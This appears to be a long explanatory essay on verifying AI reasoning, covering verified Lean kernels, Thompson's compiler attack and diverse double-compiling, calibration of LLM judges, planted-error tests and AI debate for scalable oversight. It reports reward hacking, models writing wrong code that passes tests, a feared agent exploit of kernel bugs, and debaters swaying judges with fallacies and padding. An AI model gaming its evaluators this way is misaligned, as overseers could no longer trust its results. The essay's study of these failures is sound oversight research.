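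People have to trust the axioms on other grounds. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who showed that a version of the logic behind Lean can be translated into standard set theory with some added axioms about very large infinite sets. If that logic contained a contradiction, so would this extended set theory. Mathematicians have worked with standard set theory for more than a century without finding a contradiction. This track record doesn't prove that none exists, but they could have found one. In 1901, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in an earlier version of set theory, and mathematicians had to replace its rules.

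Gödel's theorem concerns proofs inside a formal system, although some people take it to show that no mind or machine can ever assess its own reasoning. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from measuring how often a person or a model makes mistakes.

### Who checks the checker?

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and several were found in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a resulting worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being asked to.

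Lean's developers have long recommended checking important proofs with several separately written kernels. But Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can still share mistakes. Breitner wanted a kernel with a proof that it would never accept a false statement. Under his supervision, Claude models wrote a kernel called con-leche and a proof that it is consistent. Lean's official kernel has checked the proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent, as Gödel's theorem would lead one to expect (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

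There is a circle here, since one kernel certifies another. But it could go wrong only if the proof of con-leche's consistency happened to exploit a bug in the official kernel, and anyone can run that proof through other kernels too. In November 2026, when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. (The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers.)

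Even a perfectly designed kernel has to pass through a compiler, which turns the source code people write into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained the danger in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. An attacker makes two changes to a compiler's source code. The first makes the compiler add a secret password whenever it translates the program that checks passwords at login. The second makes it add both changes whenever it translates a compiler. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source code.

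From then on, anyone who reads the source code of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler doesn't help, because the corrupted version does the recompiling and puts the changes back. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't write entirely themselves.

#### Using a second tool that nobody fully trusts

David A. Wheeler developed a defence he called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. Suppose people suspect a compiler, A, that was made by compiling its own source code with itself, and they also have a second compiler, T, of different origin.

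1. They use T to compile the source code of A. The result, B, should do the same job as A, although its machine code will look different because T translates in its own way.
2. They use B to compile the source code of A again. The result is C.
3. They compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is honest, A and B follow the same source code, so they should translate it into exactly the same machine code, and C will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes, T will not have put them into B, so they will be missing from C, and the comparison will show a difference. (The method requires compilers that give the same output every time. Otherwise a difference may be harmless.)

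T doesn't have to be a good compiler. It can be slow, and it can even contain a trap of its own, as long as that trap doesn't hide the corruption in A. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that somebody had corrupted on purpose, and it exposed the corruption.

Agreement is much stronger evidence here than it is between two LLM judges. Two judges giving yes-or-no verdicts will often agree by chance or because they learned from the same text. Two long files of machine code will practically never match by chance, so a match means that either neither tool was corrupted or both were corrupted in the same way. An attacker would have had to reach both tools, and people can make that less likely by choosing a compiler from a different decade or company. But a match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code. Somebody still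 has to read the source code, just as they would have to read the statement of a theorem.

Lean's developers use a similar idea. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two kernels would share any mistake in the algorithm, but the consistency proof covers such mistakes. The kernels are compiled with different compilers, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both have the same bug.

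For most people, accepting such a result still means trusting others. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. He has a point, though outsiders can test this authority by running the check themselves. That is harder with very large proofs. When Xena's author tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. A sceptic would want someone to repeat the check on a machine that Anthropic doesn't control.

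### Running code, predictions and experiments

Most arguments are not mathematical, and many non-mathematical arguments can be tested only by observing what happens. If a system argues that a program sorts any list correctly, an evaluator can run the program on some lists. The output doesn't depend on whether the argument was persuasive.

The choice of test lists does depend on judgement. Wen and colleagues' model, for example, wrote incorrect programs that passed the tests people thought of. Testers who share a system's blind spots tend to leave out the cases it overlooked. Random inputs help because nobody has to think of them, but they may miss rare cases.

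A proof can cover every input. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura describes how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean. The new version passed its test suite, and the system then proved it correct for every possible input. But such a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. A program that leaves the data unchanged also meets that specification, though it compresses nothing.

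Predictions can provide an independent check because the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument. Suppose a system argues that a new alloy will melt at 900 °C, when most engineers expect about 1,100 °C. If it does, that is strong evidence that the system has got something right, since the result would otherwise have been surprising. The evaluator has to choose the prediction, because the system may choose a safe one, and fix it before the result is known. The prediction also has to be one that could fail, and "below 3,000 °C" is very unlikely to.

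People use judgement again when they interpret the result. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. If the alloy melts at 1,000 °C instead of the predicted temperature, the theory may be wrong, but the sample may also have been impure or the thermometer faulty.

Astronomy has a well-known example. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. Mercury's orbit didn't fit the theory either, so in 1859 he proposed another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades, but Vulcan didn't exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with general relativity. The measurements of both orbits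 were sound, but astronomers couldn't tell from them whether to look for a planet or a new theory, and because they had all learned the same physics, they naturally tried the planet first.

Like a Lean proof, an experiment tests an argument's conclusion and not its steps. Perfect experiments on every conclusion in the batch would still pass the 80 flawed arguments that reach the right answer. Testing further predictions from the same reasoning may expose some of them, because bad reasoning that happens to be right about one alloy will probably be wrong about others.

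Who runs the experiment also matters. In Epoch AI's pilot, GPT-6 Astra mistook failures caused by its own set-up for a finding. A system that designs an experiment, runs it and writes the summary can reintroduce its own errors at each stage. An evaluator who picks the test independently and sees the raw results is much better protected against them.

For some questions, no check independent of the shared judgement is available in time. No experiment run today can show whether a nuclear waste store will stay sealed for 10,000 years, and no formal statement captures whether a proposed law is fair. Evaluators have to rely on judgement here, but they can first measure how good it is on similar questions whose answers they know.

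## Can a sample of known answers calibrate a dependent evaluator?

People can calibrate an evaluator by testing it on arguments whose soundness is already known from an anchor and measuring how often it is wrong. They can then use that error rate to correct for its mistakes on arguments that have not been checked against an anchor.

Suppose the evaluator approves a share a of sound arguments and a share m of flawed ones (its miss rate). If a share s of a batch is sound, its overall approval rate A will be:

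A = s × a + (1 − s) × m

Solving for s gives the correction:

s = (A − m) / (a − m)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

In the batch of 1,000 arguments, 80% are sound, but the evaluator with a 70% miss rate approves 900, or 90%. With approval rates of 95% for sound arguments and 70% for flawed ones, the formula recovers the true share, (0.90 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.80.

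The correction estimates how many arguments are sound, but not which ones. An argument this evaluator approves still has only an 84% chance of being sound. Calibration is therefore more helpful for certifying a system than a single argument.

### A weak evaluator magnifies errors

The formula divides by the gap between the two approval rates, which is 0.25 here, so any error in the observed approval rate grows fourfold. If the evaluator happened to approve 92% of a batch instead of 90%, the estimate would rise from 80% to 88%. With a miss rate of 90%, the gap would be only 0.05 and errors would grow twentyfold. The multiplier grows without limit as the two rates approach each other. When they are equal, the evaluator approves the same share of every batch, however many arguments are sound, and the formula divides by zero.

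The two approval rates are also estimates from a limited number of known cases. If people calibrated this evaluator on 100 sound and 100 flawed arguments, Lee and colleagues' variance formula would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 97% around the estimate of 80%. If an anchor instead checked 200 arguments drawn at random from the batch, simple counting would give an interval of about 74% to 86% without using the evaluator.

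The correction doesn't require the known cases to come from the same batch as the arguments being evaluated. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the calibration set has a different share of sound arguments, as long as the evaluator approves sound arguments at the same rate in both sets, and likewise for flawed ones. Much of the difficulty with calibration comes from this condition.

The formula also doesn't help when a judge reports no errors, because scaling up zero still gives zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, describes a batch with no reported errors from a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. The study concludes that nobody can put a limit on the true error rate in such a case without independent human data.

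### How many known answers can a judge save?

Known answers are expensive to collect, so evaluators would like to use only a few and have a judge score the system's other answers. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of known answers needed by more than half.

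The theorem assumes that every answer is right or wrong and that the judge passes or fails it. People know which answers are right in a random sample of cases, and they can get the judge's verdict on as many further cases as they like. They want an unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy, meaning one that is correct on average. The theorem also assumes that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers.

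The best method under these conditions takes the system's accuracy on the sample and adjusts it according to whether the judge passed a larger or smaller share of cases there than elsewhere. For example, if the judge passed a smaller share of the sampled cases, the sample was probably harder than average, and the estimate should go up.

The proof has two steps:

1. The sample may contain more or fewer right answers than usual by chance, and the judge's verdicts can correct only the part of this variation that they predict. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, that part is ρ². The number of known answers needed can fall at most to a share 1 − ρ² of the original number.
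2. Suppose the system is wrong on a share e of the cases. The judge must then give at least as many wrong verdicts. Its most informative option is to fail every wrong answer along with an equal number of right ones. This gives ρ² = (1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e)), which approaches one half as e shrinks but never reaches it.

If the system is wrong on 20% of cases, ρ² is at most 0.375, so a judge this accurate could reduce the number of known answers needed from 200 to 125 at best. Shared errors make the reduction smaller. Dorner and colleagues also consider yes-or-no questions where the judge gets wrong everything the system gets wrong, as well as some other questions. The reduction is then at most one ninth, so people would still need at least 178 known answers.

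In experiments on two standard benchmarks, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For all seven, calibrating the judge with the human labels would have given a less precise result than using the labels directly. On an easier benchmark, calibrating the judge was the better choice.

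The theorem covers only judges that are no more accurate than the system. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, for instance, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A judge can have this advantage even over a stronger system when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The theorem also assumes a uniformly random sample, although more elaborate sampling rarely beat the limit in the experiments. It concerns a system's average accuracy on questions where known answers are available, not how well a judge calibrated on one kind of question will do on another.

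### Calibrating on one system and judging another

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that calibrating a judge once and then using it on every new system can fail badly, though it would save a lot of work. One of the tests compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same calibration made the error much worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind.

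The judge was worse at evaluating Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The gap between its approval rates for right and wrong answers was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method like the one Dorner and colleagues describe correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead about threefold.

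People often have to assume that error rates carry over from the calibration sample to other cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made the same point, calibrated it on 164 pairs, and applied the correction to 65,704. None of the 164 paired one human's comment with another's, so the paper calls the transfer to such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption".

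Calibration can also go out of date when developers tune a system to its evaluator. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* describes an experiment in which an LLM judge reordered search results and then scored them. Twelve systems received scores above 0.95 from the judge but only 0.68 to 0.72 from people. The reordering also improved the results by human standards, but much less than the judge's scores suggested.

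The same thing can happen with the batch of 1,000. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a 10% miss rate approved 78% of the arguments before training and 87% afterwards. With the old calibration, the formula estimates the sound share after training at (0.87 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 91%. That is close to the true share of 89% if training corrected the flaws, but far too high if training only replaced them with flaws this reviewer misses, which leaves the true share at 80%. Evaluators would need to recalibrate on arguments the system wrote after training, and keep those known answers out of training.

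### Planting errors on purpose

Calibration requires arguments that people know to be flawed. These can be hard to find, so researchers often plant errors in good work.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. Individual reviewers found between 30 and 71 of the errors, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were also the hardest planted flaw for models to detect, as they had been for people. Prompting models to look for omissions produced more false alarms.

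How many errors a reviewer finds depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. Models quickly found the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made a harder one. In *ProReviewer* (2026), which planted one logical error in each of 115 papers, the best system found only 27% of them, compared with Litvak's 71%. The systems also differed, so the choice of errors explains only part of that gap.

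The correction formula also requires the approval rate for sound work, which Litvak did not measure. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a better design for this, in which each reviewer sees a clean copy of every paper and three copies with planted errors. The errors are subtle, clear or blatant, so the results can show whether a reviewer catches only the obvious ones.

#### Why real errors can be harder to find

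A planted error often stands out because, unlike a real one, it usually didn't arise from the work around it. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in code for computer chips. Twelve models reviewed the same 42 designs both with real bugs, which language models had made, and with planted bugs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a planted bug may change one visible symbol, whereas a language model's bug is part of code that the model generated to look right.

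In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference. They trained small models to notice planted mistakes in multiplication and Sudoku, then tested them on mistakes the same base models had made themselves. One model's recognition rate fell from 94% to 8%, and another's from 83% to 20%. Yet the program that planted the multiplication mistakes could exactly reproduce more than 95% of the natural ones. The context in which a mistake appears therefore seems to matter as well as the mistake itself, which fits Tsui's finding that models catch few of their own mistakes even when someone else appears to have made them.

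A certificate can be too favourable if the evaluator misses a smaller share of planted errors than of real ones. If the evaluator that misses 70% of real errors missed only 50% of planted ones, the formula would estimate that 89% of the batch is sound instead of 80%.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that people found planted bugs harder to catch than natural ones in answers from OpenAI's models. But a human rater had already noticed the natural bugs. A collection of known errors leaves out those that nobody has found, and the errors an evaluator shares with the system are likely to be among them.

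Mahmud's approach avoids much of this problem because a simulator rather than a reader identified the real bugs. But six of the original 120 "bugs" were harmless quirks of the simulation, and they accounted for half of all apparent misses until Mahmud removed them. A calibration test that counts only verdicts would also credit an evaluator for rejecting flawed work for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%.

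### What disagreement can prove without any answers

Even without known answers, disagreement between evaluators limits how accurate they can both be. Suppose one evaluator approves 900 of the 1,000 arguments and another approves 600. They must disagree on at least 300, and one of them is wrong each time, so together they have made at least 300 mistakes. At least one of them has made 150 or more, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate.

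*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general test. The user chooses a minimum standard, such as getting at least half of every kind of verdict right. A program considers every possible number of questions for which each verdict is correct, and checks whether all the judges could meet the standard in each case. If they couldn't in any case, at least one judge must be below the standard. The test doesn't require the judges' errors to be independent, and it produces no false alarms as long as each question has one right answer.

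The paper's worked example has a mistake, though. Two graders each made 25 comparisons, choosing the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they can't both have been at least 50% right on every kind of verdict, but the published counts show that they could have been. If all the second grader's verdicts were correct, the first would have been right on 3 of 4 cases where the first answer was better, 10 of 18 where the second was better, and all 3 ties. The method is still sound, but it would raise an alarm here only if the standard were stricter than 50%.

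The alarm can't identify which judge is at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) also stresses in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that complete agreement rules nothing out, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the panel is reliable.

Contradictions between answers to different questions can expose errors too. For example, if an evaluator approves an argument that a law is just, and another from the same consistent premises that the law is unjust, at least one approval is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses such contradictions to estimate accuracy, but its method also treats agreement as a sign of correctness, which is risky when errors are shared.

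### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Most questions in ethics, philosophy and long-range strategy have no answer that anyone can independently verify. To calibrate an evaluator for these subjects, people therefore have to use its error rates from subjects that do have verifiable answers. The reliability of that calibration depends largely on whether the error rates carry over.

Suppose an evaluator approves 95% of sound arguments in mathematics and 10% of flawed ones. It then approves 78% of a batch of ethical arguments. With the rates from mathematics, the formula estimates that 80% of the batch is sound. But if the evaluator approves 50% of flawed arguments in ethics, only 62% of the batch is sound, and if it approves 70% of them, only 32% is. The approval rate is 78% in all three cases, so it can't show which is true.

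The best reason to extrapolate is that some flaws are the same in every subject. An argument may use "natural" to mean "common" in one line and "good" in another, much as a bad proof may change the meaning of a symbol halfway through. An evaluator that reliably catches one might well catch the other. Arguments about strategy also contain arithmetic, historical claims and predictions, many of which people can check separately. The correction still works if flawed arguments are more common in ethics than in mathematics, provided the evaluator's approval rates for sound and flawed arguments are each the same in both subjects.

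However, there are good reasons to expect different rates. All the premises of a proof should be on the page, while a plan for the next fifty years may fail because of something its author never considered. Omissions were among the hardest errors to find in the planted tests. Training may widen the difference, because developers can reward a model for correct answers in mathematics but have to rely more on people's approval in ethics. An evaluator may therefore have learned to check whether proofs are correct, but to judge moral arguments by whether people would approve of them.

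Although they come from small models on one benchmark, Fiedler's results also show that nobody should assume approval rates will carry over from one subject to another. With the same judge and the same model, the gap between approval rates fell from 0.40 in mathematics to 0.09 in biology. Both sets of questions were multiple-choice with known answers, and moving from mathematics to ethics is a much bigger step.

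#### When several answers are defensible

In ethics, people may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, studied more than 193,000 decisions about whether to remove Reddit posts. About 80% of a model's apparent misses, where human moderators had decided differently, were defensible under the written rules. In roughly 6% of cases, the model and the moderators agreed on a decision that the rules did not support.

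Another language model judged which decisions were defensible, so these percentages depend partly on its judgment. But whatever the exact percentages, if the rules permit two decisions, an answer key with only one will count some good decisions as errors. For ethical arguments, it may be better to certify only that the conclusion follows from the stated premises, and leave the choice of premises to people. This certifies less, but makes the evaluator's task more like tasks with known answers.

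#### What would justify the step?

Evaluators could use subjects where they know the answers to test whether a judge's miss rate can be extrapolated from one subject to another. They would calibrate the judge on several subjects, predict its miss rate on one they had left out, and check the prediction. Accurate predictions across subjects as different as algebra and economic history would give evaluators some reason to trust the next extrapolation, though a failure between two neighbouring sciences would be a strong reason not to trust it.

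People can check the answers to some strategic questions later. An evaluator can judge arguments about next year's events, and people can score its verdicts when the year is over. They can also test it on old plans whose results are known, as long as the model did not learn the results in training. Neither method covers plans whose effects take fifty years, but both test how the evaluator handles incomplete evidence and competing considerations, which tests using proofs do not.

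For ethics, researchers could plant flaws of reasoning in good arguments, for example by deleting a premise or changing the meaning of a word. Real flaws are probably harder to catch, so the miss rate on planted flaws would be a rough minimum for the miss rate on real ones. If it were far above the miss rate in mathematics, the calibration borrowed from mathematics would be wrong for ethics.

People may not need an exact miss rate. In the example, suppose a certificate claims only that at least 70% of the ethical arguments are sound. If the evaluator still approves 95% of sound arguments, the claim holds as long as it misses no more than 38% of flawed ones. If it approves every sound argument, the claim still holds as long as the miss rate is no more than about 27%. Showing that the miss rate is below 27% is much easier than showing that it is exactly 10%, the rate in mathematics.

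## Does debate between AI systems expose shared blind spots?

Calibration measures how many flaws an evaluator misses, but it doesn't help the evaluator see them. In a debate, a second AI system looks for the flaws and argues about them in front of the evaluator. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their judges.

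### How a debate works

Suppose one of the 200 flawed arguments says that an underground pipe is almost certainly leaking, because a detector that is right 99% of the time has raised the alarm. This ignores how rare leaks are. If one pipe in 1,000 leaks, the detector raises about ten false alarms for every real leak, so the pipe has only about a 9% chance of leaking. A judge who read the argument alone might well approve it. A debate about it could go like this:

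1. One model, the defender, argues that the pipe is almost certainly leaking. Another, the critic, argues that the evidence doesn't show this. The critic is often a copy of the defender.
2. Each attacks the weakest step in the other's case. The critic picks the step from "the detector is right 99% of the time" to "this alarm is 99% likely to be right".
3. The defender supports that step with smaller claims, and the critic disputes one of those. They continue until they disagree about something the judge can settle directly, such as how many of 999 sound pipes would set off the detector.
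4. The judge, a person or a weaker model, works out that about ten would, and the critic wins. If developers are using the debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses the term "recursive debate" for a process in which the defender splits an argument into parts, the critic says which part is wrong, and they do the same with that part. This can save the judge a great deal of reading. If they halve an argument of 1,024 steps each round, one step is left after ten rounds. Most experiments use a simpler form, in which the judge reads a few speeches from each side and then decides.

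In prover–verifier games, a related method, a model called the prover writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns from known answers to tell right ones from wrong ones. A 2024 version rewarded some provers for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions and others for getting it to accept wrong ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that these games are designed to make reasoning easy to follow, not to establish that the conclusion is true.

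Both methods assume that some participant can find the flaw and that the judge will recognise it once someone points it out.

### How a flaw can survive

If both debaters wrongly believe that any alarm from a 99% accurate detector is 99% likely to be right, the critic will attack something else, such as the detector's age. The defender will answer that objection and the judge will approve the argument, perhaps more confidently because it survived a challenge.

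The critic may instead point out how rare leaks are, but a judge who shares the defender's intuition may dismiss the objection as a technicality. The wrong side then wins even though the critic has explained the flaw.

A simple formula covers both failures. Let m be the judge's miss rate when working alone, f the share of those missed flaws that the critic finds, and r the share of these that the judge accepts as flaws once it sees them. Then:

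miss rate with debate = m × (1 − f × r)

Suppose the judge alone misses 60 of 200 flawed arguments, the critic finds the flaws in half of those 60, and the judge accepts two thirds of what the critic finds. The judge then catches 20 more, and the miss rate falls from 30% to 20%. If the critic finds none of the missed flaws, or the judge accepts none of the critic's findings, the rate stays at 30%. This calculation assumes that the defender never talks the judge out of an objection it would have made alone, and leaves out sound arguments that the critic persuades the judge to reject.

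### What the critic has to know

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt that copies make useful opponents. In Young's model, K measures how good an answer the better-informed debater can give alone, and η measures the relevant knowledge that only the other debater has. The gain from debate is:

Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

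Debaters with the same knowledge have η = 0 and gain nothing, and a little private knowledge adds almost nothing. With K = 0.8, the gain is 0.006 when η is 0.1 and 0.2 when η is 0.6, so six times as much private knowledge gives roughly thirty times the benefit.

This result compares a debate with what the better debater could achieve alone. Copies could still help a weaker judge, because a critic with no more knowledge than the defender may have more than the judge.

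Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairings of a model and a weaker judge, on programming problems and abstract logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution and then acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with it. In three pairings, hearing the critic as well as the proposer raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference.

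Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. These conditions correspond closely to f and r. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, where the judges checked solutions much less often after receiving a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but evaluators can measure both conditions before they rely on a debate. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough for problems like these.

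Copies of a model that discuss a question without a judge can settle on the same mistake. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had three copies of a small model answer questions, read one another's responses and answer again. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the copies reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) classified 100 failed group discussions by hand. In 65 of them, the models reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, one model gave the right answer, but the procedure for choosing a final answer didn't select it.

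A critic may also know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. A dishonest defender can exploit this by making an argument so long and tangled that nobody can say where it fails. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to avoid it by having the critic estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, so that the critic doesn't have to identify the false one.

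### Do judges become more accurate?

Early experiments often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported that non-expert judges became more accurate when skilled people replaced weak AI debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate had little advantage over having the judge answer directly when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Debate seems to supply missing evidence more easily than it exposes a flaw that the judge has overlooked.

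More recent studies have looked at judges who already hold an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides in some sessions, and a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side in the rest. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but stayed almost unchanged with a single copy, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

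Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for judges with mainstream views and for judges with sceptical views, an encouraging sign that it can help biased judges. But the models could cite reference sources, so part of the gain may have come from new information. The judges also still got 30% of the claims wrong.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar scientific subjects and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the debate group started unusually low and ended only moderately above chance.

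Results for LLM judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may have been chance. The researchers also put general beliefs into the judges' instructions. With a false belief, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate. With a true one, it rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Debate seems to have pushed Sonnet further towards whatever its instructions told it to believe. It corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro more often, raising its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief. (The instructions asked judges to answer from an assigned perspective, so some may have been playing a role.)

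#### When judges already know the system's answer

People who review an AI system usually know its conclusion and may expect it to be right. In *Confirmation Bias*, presented at the AAAI conference, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of this expectation. In their main experiment, which did not use debate, they gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Participants stated their confidence in each answer, read GPT-4's answer knowing that it was usually right, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

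People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Half of the participants also received research guidance written by GPT-4, but they were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest.

A preliminary experiment with 192 people included a very short debate. Everyone could question an older model, and half also saw one argument for each answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting everything it told them, but they would then have missed all its errors. Recchia and colleagues didn't test longer debates, which might work better.

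#### When debaters exploit the judge

A debater can also win by appealing to a judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's speeches to add jargon, fallacies or length, or to give the reader an early impression that would stick. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right.

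Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). The experiment used only four stories, and Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one LLM judge. It therefore shows that these tricks can work on people, but not how often debaters would use them without instructions.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn when winning is the goal. One model solved difficult mathematics problems and, in a separate role, criticised its own solutions. A weaker judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

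When the solver was trained on the judge's approval without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used an answer key. Debate can therefore limit the harm from selecting for a judge's approval, even when both debaters are the same model.

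But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. A judge that nearly always sides with the critic rejects sound arguments along with flawed ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made complicated objections harder to explain. The judge also ruled only on the final answer, so this success may not extend to right answers with bad reasoning.

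### Can the rules allow for human error?

A better critic is no help if the judge rejects correct objections. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposes a rule that allows for this. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. The share is relative to a distribution, μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it:

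1. Bob chooses a test that marks some questions as unreliable. The marked questions can make up at most ε of the distribution.
2. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob can replace the answer with any other.
3. Alice wins only if her case holds up despite Bob's changes.

When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

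In the leak example, a biased judge might say that an alarm from a detector with 99% accuracy is 99% likely to be right. Bob can mark that question and replace the answer without persuading the judge. But he can overturn correct answers just as easily, so a sound argument that depends on a single human judgement fails too. Alice therefore needs an argument that can draw on many different judgements.

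Whether she can make one depends on μ. Suppose μ covers a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overturn 10,000 answers. If only 5,000 of the questions concern pipes, he can overturn every answer about pipes, so Alice can never win an argument about pipes that needs human judgement. A commenter on Irving's proposal raises a similar objection. If μ covered only 100,000 questions, including the same 5,000, Bob could overturn at most 1,000 answers, and an argument with broad support might survive.

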